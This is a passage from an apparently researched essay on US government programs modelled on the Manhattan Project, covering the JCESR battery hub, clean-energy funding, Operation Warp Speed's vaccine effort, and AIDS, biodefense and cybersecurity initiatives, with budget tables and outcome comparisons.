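The battery hub came closest in this period to a small Manhattan Project. Chu announced the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR) in November 2012, with up to $120 million over five years. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, led a team that included four other national laboratories, five universities and several companies. The team had a measurable goal, which was to develop within five years a battery that held five times as much energy for its weight as existing batteries, at one-fifth of the cost. For cars, this meant about 400 watt-hours per kilogram and $100 per kilowatt-hour.

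Lithium-ion batteries, the kind in phones and electric cars, seemed unable to improve that much, so JCESR left them to others and looked for a successor. Its researchers tried three approaches. One replaced lithium with metals such as magnesium, whose ions carry two units of charge instead of one. Another used chemical reactions with sulfur or oxygen, which can store far more energy than moving lithium in and out of a solid. The third was a flow battery for the power grid, which stores energy in tanks of liquid.

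The team also designed complete batteries on a computer before building them, to see which chemistry could meet the targets once pumps, casings and wiring were included. This led them to drop lithium-oxygen, because a complete battery would perform only ordinarily despite the very promising reaction. But for magnesium, the researchers first had to discover a liquid that would carry its ions without breaking down and a solid that would take them in quickly. JCESR could not schedule those discoveries, just as the planners of the cancer virus program could not schedule theirs.

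At the end of the five years, JCESR had produced many published papers, patent applications, laboratory prototypes and a few start-up companies, but no battery that met both targets and none that a manufacturer was ready to produce. Form Energy drew on its work on very cheap sulfur batteries, later switched to iron, and now makes batteries for the grid. The department renewed the hub in 2018 with another $120 million. The new mission was to understand and design battery materials from the atoms up, without the earlier promise of five times the energy at a fifth of the cost.

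Meanwhile lithium-ion batteries, which JCESR had set aside, kept getting cheaper. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a pack at about $640 per kilowatt-hour in 2012, $210 in 2017 and $108 in 2025. Without adjusting for inflation, the price fell to one-fifth of its 2012 level in a little over a decade. The batteries also stored more energy for their weight, but the improvement was far less than fivefold.

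### The case against the model

Two groups of scholars argued early on that a Manhattan Project was the wrong way to get clean technology. In *A “Manhattan Project” for climate change?*, Yang and Oppenheimer (2007) begin by comparing the customers. The government paid the bomb's contractors all their costs plus a fee and was certain to take the product. Clean energy has to win over private buyers, and no official can guarantee the sale. They argue that a peacetime program loses the guaranteed sale, the central command and the protection from politics, and keeps only the subsidy.

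They argue that subsidizing research corrects the smaller of two market failures, which is that companies do too little research because competitors can copy the results. The larger failure is that people who burn fossil fuels don't pay for the damage. Suppose a utility can make electricity from coal for 5 cents and from a clean source for 8, and research brings the 8 down to 6. The utility still burns coal. If a tax or an emissions permit adds 2 cents to the coal power, the utility switches, and every company that might sell clean equipment has a reason to improve it. Economists call the research subsidy a "technology push" and the change in what buyers want a "demand pull".

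Yang and Oppenheimer therefore wanted emissions limits like those in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, with companies free to trade permits and choose their own technology. They cited the Synthetic Fuels Corporation as a warning against letting officials choose the technology. Synthetic fuel did succeed in South Africa, but they pointed out that the government there ordered oil companies to shut down some of their refining capacity and bought most of the output. They wanted more research, and conceded that the financial scale of the Manhattan Project might be appropriate. But they objected to the project's way of working and to offering it in place of regulation, writing that the greenhouse effect "cannot be simply researched away".

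Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) also call the model inappropriate in *Technology policy and global warming*, an article in the journal *Research Policy*. In an essay of the same name for the British foundation Nesta, Mowery and colleagues put more weight on what happens after the invention. The first version of a new technology is usually expensive and unreliable, and clean energy has to replace equipment that engineers have spent decades improving. Buyers find the faults, manufacturers fix them, and the next buyers get something better. A program that ends when the device first works misses most of this improvement. Mowery and colleagues thought early buyers might need subsidies even if fossil fuel prices reflected their full cost.

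Their best example is American computing. From the 1940s the armed forces paid for research on computers and later semiconductors, and bought the products at premium prices when most civilians could not yet afford them. Military buyers often required a chip maker to share its methods with a second supplier, which spread the knowledge. Costs fell, and by the late 1950s civilian sales were growing. As in the Manhattan Project, the government was an important customer, but many agencies bought from many firms over decades, and the product ended up in private hands.

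### How solar panels and batteries became cheap

Solar power and batteries are a good test of these arguments because most of their price decline came later. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from 46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.4 cents in 2023.

Much of this happened as the critics described. From 2000, Germany guaranteed people who installed solar panels a high price for their power for twenty years. Manufacturers could count on buyers, and Chinese companies, with help from their own government, built ever larger factories to supply them. Phones and laptops, and later electric cars, created a similar market for lithium-ion batteries. Historically, the price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total ever produced has doubled. Six doublings would therefore bring the price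 down to about a quarter of its starting level (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and between 2008 and 2022 it fell further than that. Lower prices also increase sales, so the pattern does not prove that growing production caused the whole fall. Still, it is hard to see how a five-year project in a few laboratories could have replaced that growth in production.

The critics were less right about which policies would create demand. Both groups wanted a price on carbon above all. The United States never adopted a national one. The House passed a permit-trading bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Demand came mostly from subsidies and from rules requiring utilities to buy clean power. Yang and Oppenheimer had expected product subsidies to be expensive and considered their effect "highly uncertain". The subsidies were expensive, but their effect on prices was very large.

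Research still mattered. Bell Laboratories produced the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and scientists worked out the chemistry of lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s and 1980s, long before there were buyers to subsidize. Chu's department also had a success with a numerical goal. Its SunShot program, which he named after the moon shot, set out in 2011 to cut the cost of power from large solar plants to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020, and the department announced in 2017 that the country had reached that goal. It gave much of the credit to cheaper hardware, a good deal of which came from factories in Asia that SunShot did not run.

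Supporters of a clean energy Manhattan Project can fairly reply that nobody tried one. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* reports that federal spending on energy research never rose above 0.1 percent of the economy, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Los Alamos alone cost about eight times as much as JCESR's first five years, adjusted for inflation. With that kind of budget, JCESR could have hired more teams and tried more materials, and might have found a good one.

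But the reply is only a partial answer to the objection. Yang and Oppenheimer had already granted that the sums might need to be that large. Even with more funding, JCESR would have needed a manufacturer to build its battery, and car companies would have had to prefer it to lithium-ion packs, whose price fell by two-thirds in the same five years. More research money would probably have produced more inventions, and some of them sooner, but it would not have supplied buyers for them.

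### The surge of 2021 and 2022

When Congress did spend heavily, it spent mostly on getting technology into use. The Rhodium Group's *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation* found that the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Department of Energy a one-time increase of $85 billion for clean energy innovation, more than five times its ordinary appropriations for that purpose over the same three years. About $82 billion was for demonstration, which means building early plants in real conditions, and deployment, which means helping people install what already works. These figures exclude the 2022 law's tax credits, which were worth far more. This spending followed the advice of Mowery and colleagues more closely than Alexander's. Because so little of it paid for research, it does not show what research could achieve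 with funding on a wartime scale.

It also had as many purposes as Alexander's lists. Power grids, buildings and nuclear reactors received the most money. The larger programs included $3.5 billion to make poorer families' homes more efficient and about $6 billion to keep existing reactors from closing.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 opposed to federal support for wind and solar power. In July Congress passed an act that took back all the money from the 2022 law that agencies had not yet committed. The act also reduced the demand pull as well as the push, because it ended the tax credit for buying an electric car after September and cut short the credits for wind and solar plants. In October the department announced it was canceling another $7.6 billion in awards.

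Congress protected more of the annual research budget. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $888 million for the office that handles renewable energy and efficiency. Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates that Congress gave the office $1.95 billion in new money and added leftover infrastructure funds to bring the total to $3.1 billion, 10 percent less than the year before. Funding fell 31 percent for solar research and 27 percent for wind research, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. ARPA-E's budget fell from $460 million to $350 million; the administration had requested $200 million. The office that Congress created in 2021 to run demonstration projects received no new money.

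The proposals for fiscal year 2027 go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), updated in June, reports that the administration requested no money for wind, solar and hydrogen research, which received $480 million the year before, and that the House Appropriations Committee agreed. The administration also wanted to cancel $15.2 billion of unspent infrastructure money, but the committee's bill contains only about $4 billion of rescissions and offsets in total, so it must leave out most of that cancellation. The bill would give ARPA-E $300 million.

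The same bill would move another $2.7 billion of the infrastructure money to demonstrations of small nuclear reactors, keep fusion research at about $800 million, and raise the budget of the department's main computing program to nearly $1.2 billion. Nuclear power, fusion and computing were all on Alexander's 2019 list, as was solar power, which would lose its federal research money under the bill.

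## Operation Warp Speed, a call that was largely carried out

On May 15, 2020, a little over a year after Alexander's second speech, President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a program whose one goal was to produce a Covid-19 vaccine by the end of the year. It had almost no limit on its spending. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine 210 days later, on December 11. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022), an account by officials who took part, gives the previous record for a new vaccine as more than four years, for mumps.

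### From MP2 to Warp Speed

People were comparing the search for a vaccine to the Manhattan Project before Operation Warp Speed existed. In February 2020 Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, sent the White House coronavirus task force a memo advocating a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines, according to a news report on the 1619 Education website. In late April the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about a group of scientists and billionaires pushing for a Manhattan Project against Covid-19, as Smith recalls in *‘A Manhattan Project for COVID-19’*. Around the same time, a former congressman called Moncef Slaoui, a retired vaccine executive, to ask his opinion of something that looked like the Manhattan Project, Slaoui told the Milken Institute (2020).

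Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Peter Marks of the FDA were already planning such a project, according to a *Vanity Fair* extract from Nocera and McLean's book on the pandemic (2023). Kadlec, an amateur military historian, called the plan MP2, for Manhattan Project Two, while Marks, a *Star Trek* fan, called it Warp Speed. On April 10 they briefed the health secretary, Alex Azar, and the three agreed that "Manhattan Project" gave the wrong impression.

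The Manhattan Project name still appeared in the news. Jacobs and Armstrong (2020), in *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine*, reported a "Manhattan Project-style effort" at the end of April, and Trump called it the biggest undertaking of its kind "since the Manhattan Project", according to The Daily Signal's *‘Operation Warp Speed’ Seeks COVID-19 Vaccine by January*. Kadlec used the slogan in private about a program he was in a position to start, whereas most people who use it are asking somebody else to act.

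### What scientists knew in early 2020

Azar has said ever since that the program was about execution, not discovery. He told Statecraft that more than a hundred possible vaccines existed when the program began. His team also knew that most people recovered from Covid-19, so the body could make antibodies against the virus, and a vaccine only had to provoke the same response. He rejects calls for a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease because researchers still disagree about what causes it.

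Much of the research behind the vaccines was years old. At NIH, Barney Graham and Jason McLellan had studied a different virus whose surface protein changes shape, which makes it hard for the immune system to recognize. They found a way to lock such proteins in one shape. When Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence on January 10, 2020, McLellan's laboratory applied the method to its spike protein, as the journalist Brendan Borrell explains in Scientific American's *Surprising Conflicts and Collaborations Built the Coronavirus Vaccines*.

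The biotechnology company Moderna built a vaccine around that design, though it has since said it arrived at a similar design independently. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. The injected mRNA enters a person's cells, which then make the spike protein, and the immune system learns to attack it. Azar told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the government had worked with Moderna on mRNA for about a decade. NIH scientists had a design by January 13, and the first human trial began about eight weeks later.

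Nobody had brought an mRNA vaccine to market, though. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House task force, objected to relying on the technology, according to people at the meetings. Pfizer's scientists planned their trial assuming the vaccine would prevent 60 percent of cases, as a good flu vaccine does. As with the bomb in December 1942, nobody could be certain the technology would work until somebody had tried it at full scale.

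Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Baylor College of Medicine, had developed a vaccine against SARS, an earlier coronavirus, with a federal grant that ended in 2017. He couldn't find the money to test it in people. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that it might have given some protection against Covid-19 and that "we had it in the freezer". His claim is untested, but it suggests that by 2020 the lack of a buyer was holding back coronavirus vaccines more than a lack of ideas.

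### Two departments and two heads

HHS had scientists but little experience moving freight or building factories, so Azar called Defense Secretary Mark Esper, who offered the whole department's help. The two departments signed a formal agreement on June 5. Slaoui took charge of the science. He had supervised the development of seven vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), and he was the only one of the six people interviewed for the job who said he could deliver a vaccine by the end of 2020. General Gustave Perna, who had run the Army's supply command, became chief operating officer. Carlo de Notaristefani ran manufacturing, as he had done for two large drug companies.

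Nocera and McLean compare Slaoui to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists at Los Alamos, and Perna to Groves. The comparison is slightly inexact, because Oppenheimer worked for Groves, whereas Slaoui and Perna shared the leadership and answered to two cabinet secretaries. In practice, each was free to make his own decisions in his field. Slaoui had said at his interview that he would resign at the first political interference. Azar and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, kept the rest of the White House away, and de Notaristefani approvingly remembered the team as "almost forgotten".

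Slaoui's most important decision was which vaccines to support. His team narrowed a list of about 100 to 14 and then to eight. When a meeting on the choice bogged down in arguments about mRNA, he ended it by announcing that the program would back three technologies and naming the companies. Like the bomb project, the program pursued parallel approaches. Besides mRNA, he chose viral vectors, which use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, and protein vaccines, which contain pieces of the coronavirus. His authority did not extend to the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, which Azar had Kadlec and Marks negotiate separately.

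The table shows the first large order from each of the six developers, using figures from Nocera and McLean, HHS and National Public Radio (NPR).

| Developer | Technology | First large order | Doses (million) | Cost per dose | First authorized in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 100 | $19.50 | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | about $1.5 billion | 100 | about $15 | December 2020 |
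| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1 billion | 100 | $10 | February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 | $16 | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | 100 | $21 | Never |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 300 | $4 | Never |

The costs per dose aren't strictly comparable, because some orders also covered trials and factories, while Moderna and Johnson & Johnson received separate awards for development. A little over half of this money, $4.9 billion, went to the three vaccines that Americans hardly used. The government couldn't know in advance which vaccines it would need, and this spending would have been a bargain if the mRNA vaccines had failed.

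### Running the steps at the same time

Drug companies normally test a vaccine on a few dozen people, study the results, raise money for a larger trial, and build a production line only once they are confident they will have a vaccine to sell. This limits how much they can lose, but it takes years. Warp Speed paid for all the steps in advance so that they could overlap. Companies set up sites for the final trials while the first volunteers were still under observation. The GAO concluded that development followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as overlapping trial phases, so the time saved did not come from skipping tests.

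Large trials saved time too. Researchers give half the volunteers the vaccine and the other half a placebo, then wait for people to catch the disease. Suppose one unvaccinated person in a hundred falls ill over two months. A trial of 3,000 people produces about 15 cases in the placebo group, too few to conclude much, while a trial of 30,000 produces about 150. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people. In its final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162 ≈ 0.95).

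Marks had wanted a single trial that compared every vaccine with one placebo group. Some NIH officials feared that a safety problem with one vaccine would halt the entire trial. They settled on separate trials with nearly the same rules.

The factories were the most expensive gamble. De Notaristefani planned capacity for 300 million doses of each of the six vaccines, 1.8 billion in all, because he didn't know which ones the country would need. That meant opening or expanding 23 plants. Perna told the Senate in June that manufacturing before the FDA's approval was a "considered risk", according to the U.S. Army's *Operation Warp Speed on track for end-of-year vaccine delivery*. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the bomb plants, helped with $1.2 billion of construction.

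Equipment was scarce everywhere. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the government give a contract a priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill that order before others. The wait for plastic bags to hold finished vaccine was 48 weeks, but the program needed them in 12, so a Defense Department expert went to the supplier and had the order moved up. FDAnews, citing a GAO study, reports that the two departments had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts by December 2020. One plant still waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. Army officers worked inside the factories to spot such delays, and military cargo planes collected machinery from abroad.

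### A buyer before there was a product

In 2014, GSK dropped other work to make an Ebola vaccine. The outbreak faded before the vaccine was ready, and the governments that had been calling Slaoui every day lost interest. Companies remembered this, so appealing to their public spirit was unlikely to be enough in 2020.

Azar found that funding research was not enough either. In March HHS had awarded Johnson & Johnson $456 million for a vaccine. When he asked how many doses the government would get, when they would arrive and what they would cost, he learned that the deal covered none of this. He describes the award as a grant, whereas Warp Speed's contracts specified doses and prices.

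Pfizer needed the least help. It paid for its own research, trials and factories because it thought government money would slow it down, and it could afford to, with revenue of nearly $52 billion in 2019. But it wanted a guaranteed sale, and in July the government agreed through Warp Speed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorized the vaccine. The agreement also gave Slaoui some influence over the company. In NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021), Slaoui said that Pfizer saw no reason to design its trial to match the others, since it wasn't taking government money, and that he replied that the government would commit to buying only a vaccine it could compare with the rest.

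Pfizer's vaccine was the first the FDA authorized, which makes it harder to say how much credit Warp Speed deserves. Nocera and McLean think some companies would have succeeded without the government, but probably years later. A delay of years seems too long for Pfizer, which announced its results on November 9, a week before Moderna. It is more plausible for Moderna, which received about $10 billion in federal money and had never brought a product to market. The program's effect on supply is easier to see. European countries ordered doses but did little to expand production, and they waited months longer for widely available vaccines.

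Most of the contracts avoided the normal federal procurement rules. The program relied heavily on "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form that Congress created for research and prototypes. It sent more than $6 billion through Advanced Technology International, a defense contract manager, which then made the awards to the vaccine companies. This was quick and let each company negotiate its own terms. Pfizer kept almost all its rights to the invention and avoided the clauses that usually protect taxpayers.

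### Money that Congress had already voted

The program began without its own appropriation. Azar's team took $10 billion from the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, in which Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had put extra money for the national medical stockpile, and took more from a fund for hospitals. A Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee report put the investment in vaccines at about $12.6 billion by September 1. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Operation Warp Speed’s $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine* put the budget at as much as $18 billion by late October. By the end of 2021 the contracts came to more than $46 billion, including treatments, tests and supplies. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2021 dollars.

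Roosevelt had also paid for the early work on the bomb with money that Congress had voted for other purposes. Azar was more open about it, and says he kept the leading appropriators of both parties informed. But he doubts the program would have happened if he had needed a new law. He thinks the White House budget office would not have let him ask for one, fearing that members of Congress would attach their own projects until a $26 billion request became a half-trillion-dollar bill. Spending also drew little scrutiny at the time. The government had just spent about $2 trillion on relief, and any sum that shortened the pandemic looked cheap.

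### Fewer doses than promised

When Trump announced Warp Speed, its goal was 100 million doses by November and 300 million by January 2021. In October Paul Mango, Azar's deputy chief of staff, still expected more than 100 million by the end of the year. The GAO found that the contracts with Pfizer and Moderna called for only 55 million doses in total by then.

Pfizer was due to provide 40 million of those. In late summer it said it would have 50 million, but it lowered that to 22 million by early December and 18 million later that month, and it released 16 million. Mango told NPR that Pfizer had concealed the truth. Pfizer denied this. Its contract called the delivery dates "estimated" and gave the government no clear right to check the reasons for a delay. Warp Speed had people inside the other companies' factories, but its officials visited Pfizer's main vaccine plant only three times in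 2020. Pfizer had also limited the government's involvement by refusing development money.

Slaoui thought it was an unbelievable achievement to have tens of millions of doses within a year, and he considered the delays a normal part of making vaccines. Azar called the original target a "big hairy audacious goal", meant to motivate people. Both have a point, but state officials were planning clinics around these numbers. They asked for written forecasts and got estimates that went up and down, sometimes depending on who was speaking.

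Warp Speed had planned how to ship vaccine to the states, down to armed escorts and kits of needles, but it left the states to organize most of the vaccinations. In mid-October the National Governors Association sent the administration a long list of questions about funding and storage. In December more than ten states learned they would get far less of Pfizer's vaccine than they had expected, and Perna took the blame for what he called a planning error. By December 30 Americans had received fewer than 3 million shots, although officials had spoken of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of the year.

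By the middle of 2021, about five months after Trump's date, the country had enough vaccine for everyone who wanted it. Hall and Packard report 582 million doses delivered in the United States by December 31, 2021, and another 150 million sent abroad. The domestic total was nearly twice the 300 million doses Trump had promised. Hall and Packard describe the original objective as 300 million full courses of vaccine, whereas 300 million doses, at two per person, would have covered 150 million people.

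The government bought every dose, but it still had to persuade people to take them. The planners had assumed that public health was not political, and they assigned no communications staff at first. They found that the speed they were proud of made some people suspicious. Perna later called the communication strategy ineffective. By the end of 2021, 207 million Americans had completed their vaccinations, a little over 60 percent of the population.

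The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated that vaccination had prevented about 1.1 million deaths in the United States by November 2021, based on a model of how the epidemic would have gone without a vaccine. Warp Speed deserves credit only for the deaths prevented by having vaccines earlier and in larger quantities, but at that winter's death rates, getting them even a few months earlier saved a great many lives.

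### The plant in Baltimore

In June 2020 the program gave Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract without competition. Emergent had sold the government anthrax vaccine for years, and Kadlec had once been its paid consultant. The company said it had worked with administrations of both parties. It was one of the few firms with spare factory space, and both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca hired it to make their vaccines at its Baltimore plant. De Notaristefani said his team did in six months what normally takes three years, including hiring some 500 people there.

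In early 2021, workers at Emergent's plant contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant, so none of the ruined batch reached the public. Production stopped in April, and the government ended the contract that November. Congressional investigators later found that Emergent had destroyed or would have to discard nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine because of poor quality control.

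Groves had accepted this kind of waste at the gaseous diffusion works. Warp Speed could withstand the loss because it had other vaccines. But the program's officials had helped create the risk of making two companies' products in one hurriedly staffed building, and the main protection against it was a regulator they did not control.

### Who could check the program

The FDA's independence mattered even more to the vaccines' approval. The agency could withhold authorization, and Groves had faced nobody with that kind of power over the bomb. Trump complained that the FDA was delaying vaccines until after the November election, but its officials still asked for about two months of safety data after the volunteers' second shots, which ruled out an authorization before the vote. The vaccine companies publicly promised not to apply without proof from a large trial.

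Congress and the GAO could also examine the work while it was going on. In February, two months after the first authorization, GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) covered the manufacturing problems, and another report that spring covered the contracts and the difficult start to vaccinations.

The public saw less, because HHS released the first contracts only after Freedom of Information Act requests, and with large parts blacked out. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued for more in October 2020. The money was also hard to follow from outside because so much of it passed through Advanced Technology International. Slaoui worked as a contractor for a nominal dollar, so federal ethics rules on disclosing and selling shares did not apply to him. He sold his Moderna shares but kept a stake worth millions in GSK, a partner in one of the six vaccines. He promised to donate any gains and said he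 had stayed out of the negotiation over that vaccine.

Hall and Packard give a more favorable account. They say the program gave unredacted contracts to the GAO and to congressional committees on request, and eventually put most of the large ones online. HHS's *Operation Warp Speed FOIA Records* lists many of them, including Pfizer's. Hall and Packard also say that the contracts must have been handled carefully because no company filed a protest against any of them with the GAO, but this is weak evidence because the GAO generally does not hear protests against "other transaction" awards. Overall, official auditors could see what they needed, while reporters and voters had to wait until the important deals were done.

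### What became of it

President Biden's team dropped the name in January 2021 but kept the organization, which became the Countermeasures Acceleration Group that May. It closed on December 31, 2021, and passed its work to a new office in HHS. Azar thinks the government should be able to call on the military's logistics staff again in an emergency, because a standing HHS team would lose its skills while waiting for the next pandemic.

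In 2023 the Biden administration started Project NextGen, a $5 billion effort to develop better Covid vaccines. Diamond reports in *Don't call it Operation Warp Speed 2* that officials did not want it called a second Warp Speed. Azar agreed that it wasn't one, since it funded development without committing the government to buy anything.

Trump returned to office in 2025 and chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. In May HHS canceled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu, including bird flu. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and said it would start no new ones through the agency that had funded Moderna in 2020. It kept a few late-stage contracts. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory viruses, a judgment most vaccine scientists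 reject. In December an international fund, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, agreed to give Moderna up to $54 million to begin a final trial of its bird flu vaccine in 2026.

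## What the calls usually produced

Operation Warp Speed came closer to its stated goal than any other program that followed a call for a new Manhattan Project. The table lists answers to the six questions for all the main cases, with the original project in the first row. The last two columns show the resulting institution and how the outcome compared with the goal.

| Program | Science ready? | One definable goal? | Who would use it? | Did the money come and last? | In charge | Who could check? | Institution that resulted | Outcome against the goal |
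|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Mostly | Yes | Government | Yes, at four or five times the plan | Groves | Almost nobody | Manhattan Engineer District | Bomb tested in July 1945 |
| War on Cancer, 1971 | No | No | Doctors and patients | Yes, more than tripling in six years | No single person | Congress and a presidential panel | A stronger National Cancer Institute, still inside NIH | No cure by 1976; death rate well down since 1991 |
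| Project Independence, 1973 | Mostly | No | Private buyers | Research money rose until 1979, then fell | Nobody | Congress and the courts | Department of Energy | Oil imports slightly higher in 1980 than in 1973 |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980 | Yes, but not at a price anyone would pay | Yes | Private buyers | No | A board, often without a quorum | Congress and GAO | The Corporation, closed in 1986 | A tiny fraction of the 1987 target |
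| Fusion act, 1980 | Partly | Yes | Nobody had committed | No | Energy Department officials | Congress and GAO | None; the existing program carried on | No demonstration plant by 2000 |
| Clean energy, 2008 and 2019 | Depends on the goal | No | Mostly private buyers | In bursts | Nobody | Congress | Research hubs and a reactor program | Much cheaper solar power and batteries, mostly for other reasons; no advanced reactor in five years |
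| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Mostly | Yes | Government | Yes | Slaoui and Perna | FDA, Congress and GAO | A temporary joint office, closed in 2021 | Vaccine on time; doses about five months late |

ARPA-E is missing from the clean energy row because it predates Alexander's first speech.

### Three programs in the same dollars

In 2009, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with federal research on energy technology since the first oil shock. All sums are in 2008 dollars.

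| Program | Total ($ billion) | Years | Average per year ($ billion) | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 22 | 5 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 98 | 14 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 118 | 35 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 only | 40 | 6 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more than Apollo in total, and for six years its annual spending matched Apollo's average. But the money was spread across everything from coal to fusion, and it came from a larger economy. Dollar figures show what researchers could buy, but share of GDP is a better measure of how much the country was willing to give up. By that measure, energy research never got more than a quarter of what the Manhattan Project and Apollo each got.

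CRS concluded that the two older programs might be useful as a guide to funding, but that two differences limited the comparison with energy.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each answered a threat with a concrete goal: to build a bomb before Germany did, and to land on the moon before the Soviet Union could dominate space. Worry about oil produced a less concrete goal, which was energy that came from many sources, sold at a competitive price and did little environmental damage. Those aims often conflict. Shale oil, for example, was domestic but far too expensive.

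The other difference was that the government was the customer for the bomb and the moon rockets, while the customers for energy were private buyers. Their demand for a new technology depends heavily on factors outside any research program's control, such as the price of oil.

CRS is a little generous in calling Apollo's goal "clear and singular", since it also lists five official goals, including preeminence in space and a program of lunar science. Apollo's advantage was that one of the five clearly came first, and nobody could dispute whether it had been met.

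In January 2009, a House bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence set numerical targets for seven goals to give energy the same kind of clarity. For instance, solar power was to cost no more than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and biofuel no more than 5 percent above gasoline. But the bill still had seven goals rather than one, and its main tools were a summit, a commission, research support and cash prizes, none of which would have guaranteed a buyer for the resulting technology. In June, its supporters offered it as a replacement for the House's bill on emissions permits and lost 172 to 256.

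In GOOD magazine's *Blow Up the Manhattan Project*, historians Richard Rhodes and Peter Kuznick both suggested the Apollo program as a more accurate comparison than the Manhattan Project. Robert Norris thought neither model would work and that the country would have to "make it up anew".

### AIDS, biodefense and computer networks

Less famous calls are a useful check on the cases in the table because fewer people have had reason to use them as lessons.

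In May 1992 Bill Clinton, then running for president, promised a "Manhattan-type project" to cure AIDS, according to *William Jefferson Clinton* (Turner and Michael, 1997), an angry account by two founders of the Washington branch of the protest group ACT UP. The following year Congress gave an existing coordinating office at NIH control over AIDS research money, but a bill for a separate cure project died in 1995. In 1997 Clinton set a different goal, an AIDS vaccine "within the next decade", and compared it to the moon landing, but no vaccine came.

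In a 2005 speech (*Frist Calls For Manhattan Project For The 21st Century*), Senate majority leader Bill Frist called for a project against epidemics and biological weapons that would make it possible to detect any new infection, engineer a cure and distribute it in time. He named no agency or date and, according to California Healthline's *Frist Supports Biodefense Initiative To Combat Bioterrorism*, had no cost estimate. In December 2006 Congress created BARDA, a biodefense development agency inside the Department of Health and Human Services. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)* ties the law that created BARDA to Hurricane Katrina and the threat of pandemic flu, so his speech deserves little of the credit.

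The call on cybersecurity described a program that had already begun. In January 2008 President George W. Bush ordered an initiative to protect federal networks, and in April his homeland security secretary said it would "almost be like a Manhattan project" (Chertoff (2008), in *Remarks by Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff to the 2008 RSA Conference*). Two years later, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2010) found that agencies had overlapping duties, that it was unclear who coordinated them, and that nobody had measures of whether the initiative was working. In 2018 a White House advisory committee voted to recommend a cybersecurity "Moonshot" (Axios, *One small step for a decade-long security "moonshot"*, 2018).

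### More money for a while

Budgets rose after most of the successful calls but seldom stayed high for long. Federal spending on energy technology peaked six years after Nixon announced Project Independence and then collapsed. CRS found the same rapid rise and decline in funding for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The decline did no harm there because both programs had already achieved their goals, but it would harm a program that still needed twenty years of work.

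Cancer and fusion are exceptions in opposite directions. The National Cancer Institute's appropriation kept rising. Fusion's budget grew by about a tenth, adjusted for inflation, in the two years after the 1980 act, but by 1990 it was 40 percent lower than in 1980.

It is also unclear how much of the money the calls themselves raised, since an oil embargo or a pandemic can prompt both the slogan and the spending. AIDS is a good test because the epidemic had been growing for a decade before Clinton's promise. According to the Treatment Action Group, an AIDS research campaign, NIH's AIDS budget grew from $3.4 million in 1982 to $800 million in 1991. It grew only 7.6 percent in 1991, down from 24 percent the year before, and that was the year ACT UP first proposed an all-out project. Mary Lasker's cancer campaign also began when NIH's budget stopped growing quickly. Campaigners seem to turn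 to the slogan when ordinary lobbying has stopped working.

The AIDS budget then tripled, to $2.4 billion in 2002, according to *Reforming NIH AIDS Research, Boosting the Budget, and Revitalizing the Basic Science* (Harrington, 2012). But by then Clinton and Congress were doubling the budget of NIH as a whole. AIDS received 9.7 percent of the NIH budget in fiscal year 1991 and about 10 percent in 2012, so over two decades its funding grew hardly any faster than the total.

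### Existing agencies and ordinary powers

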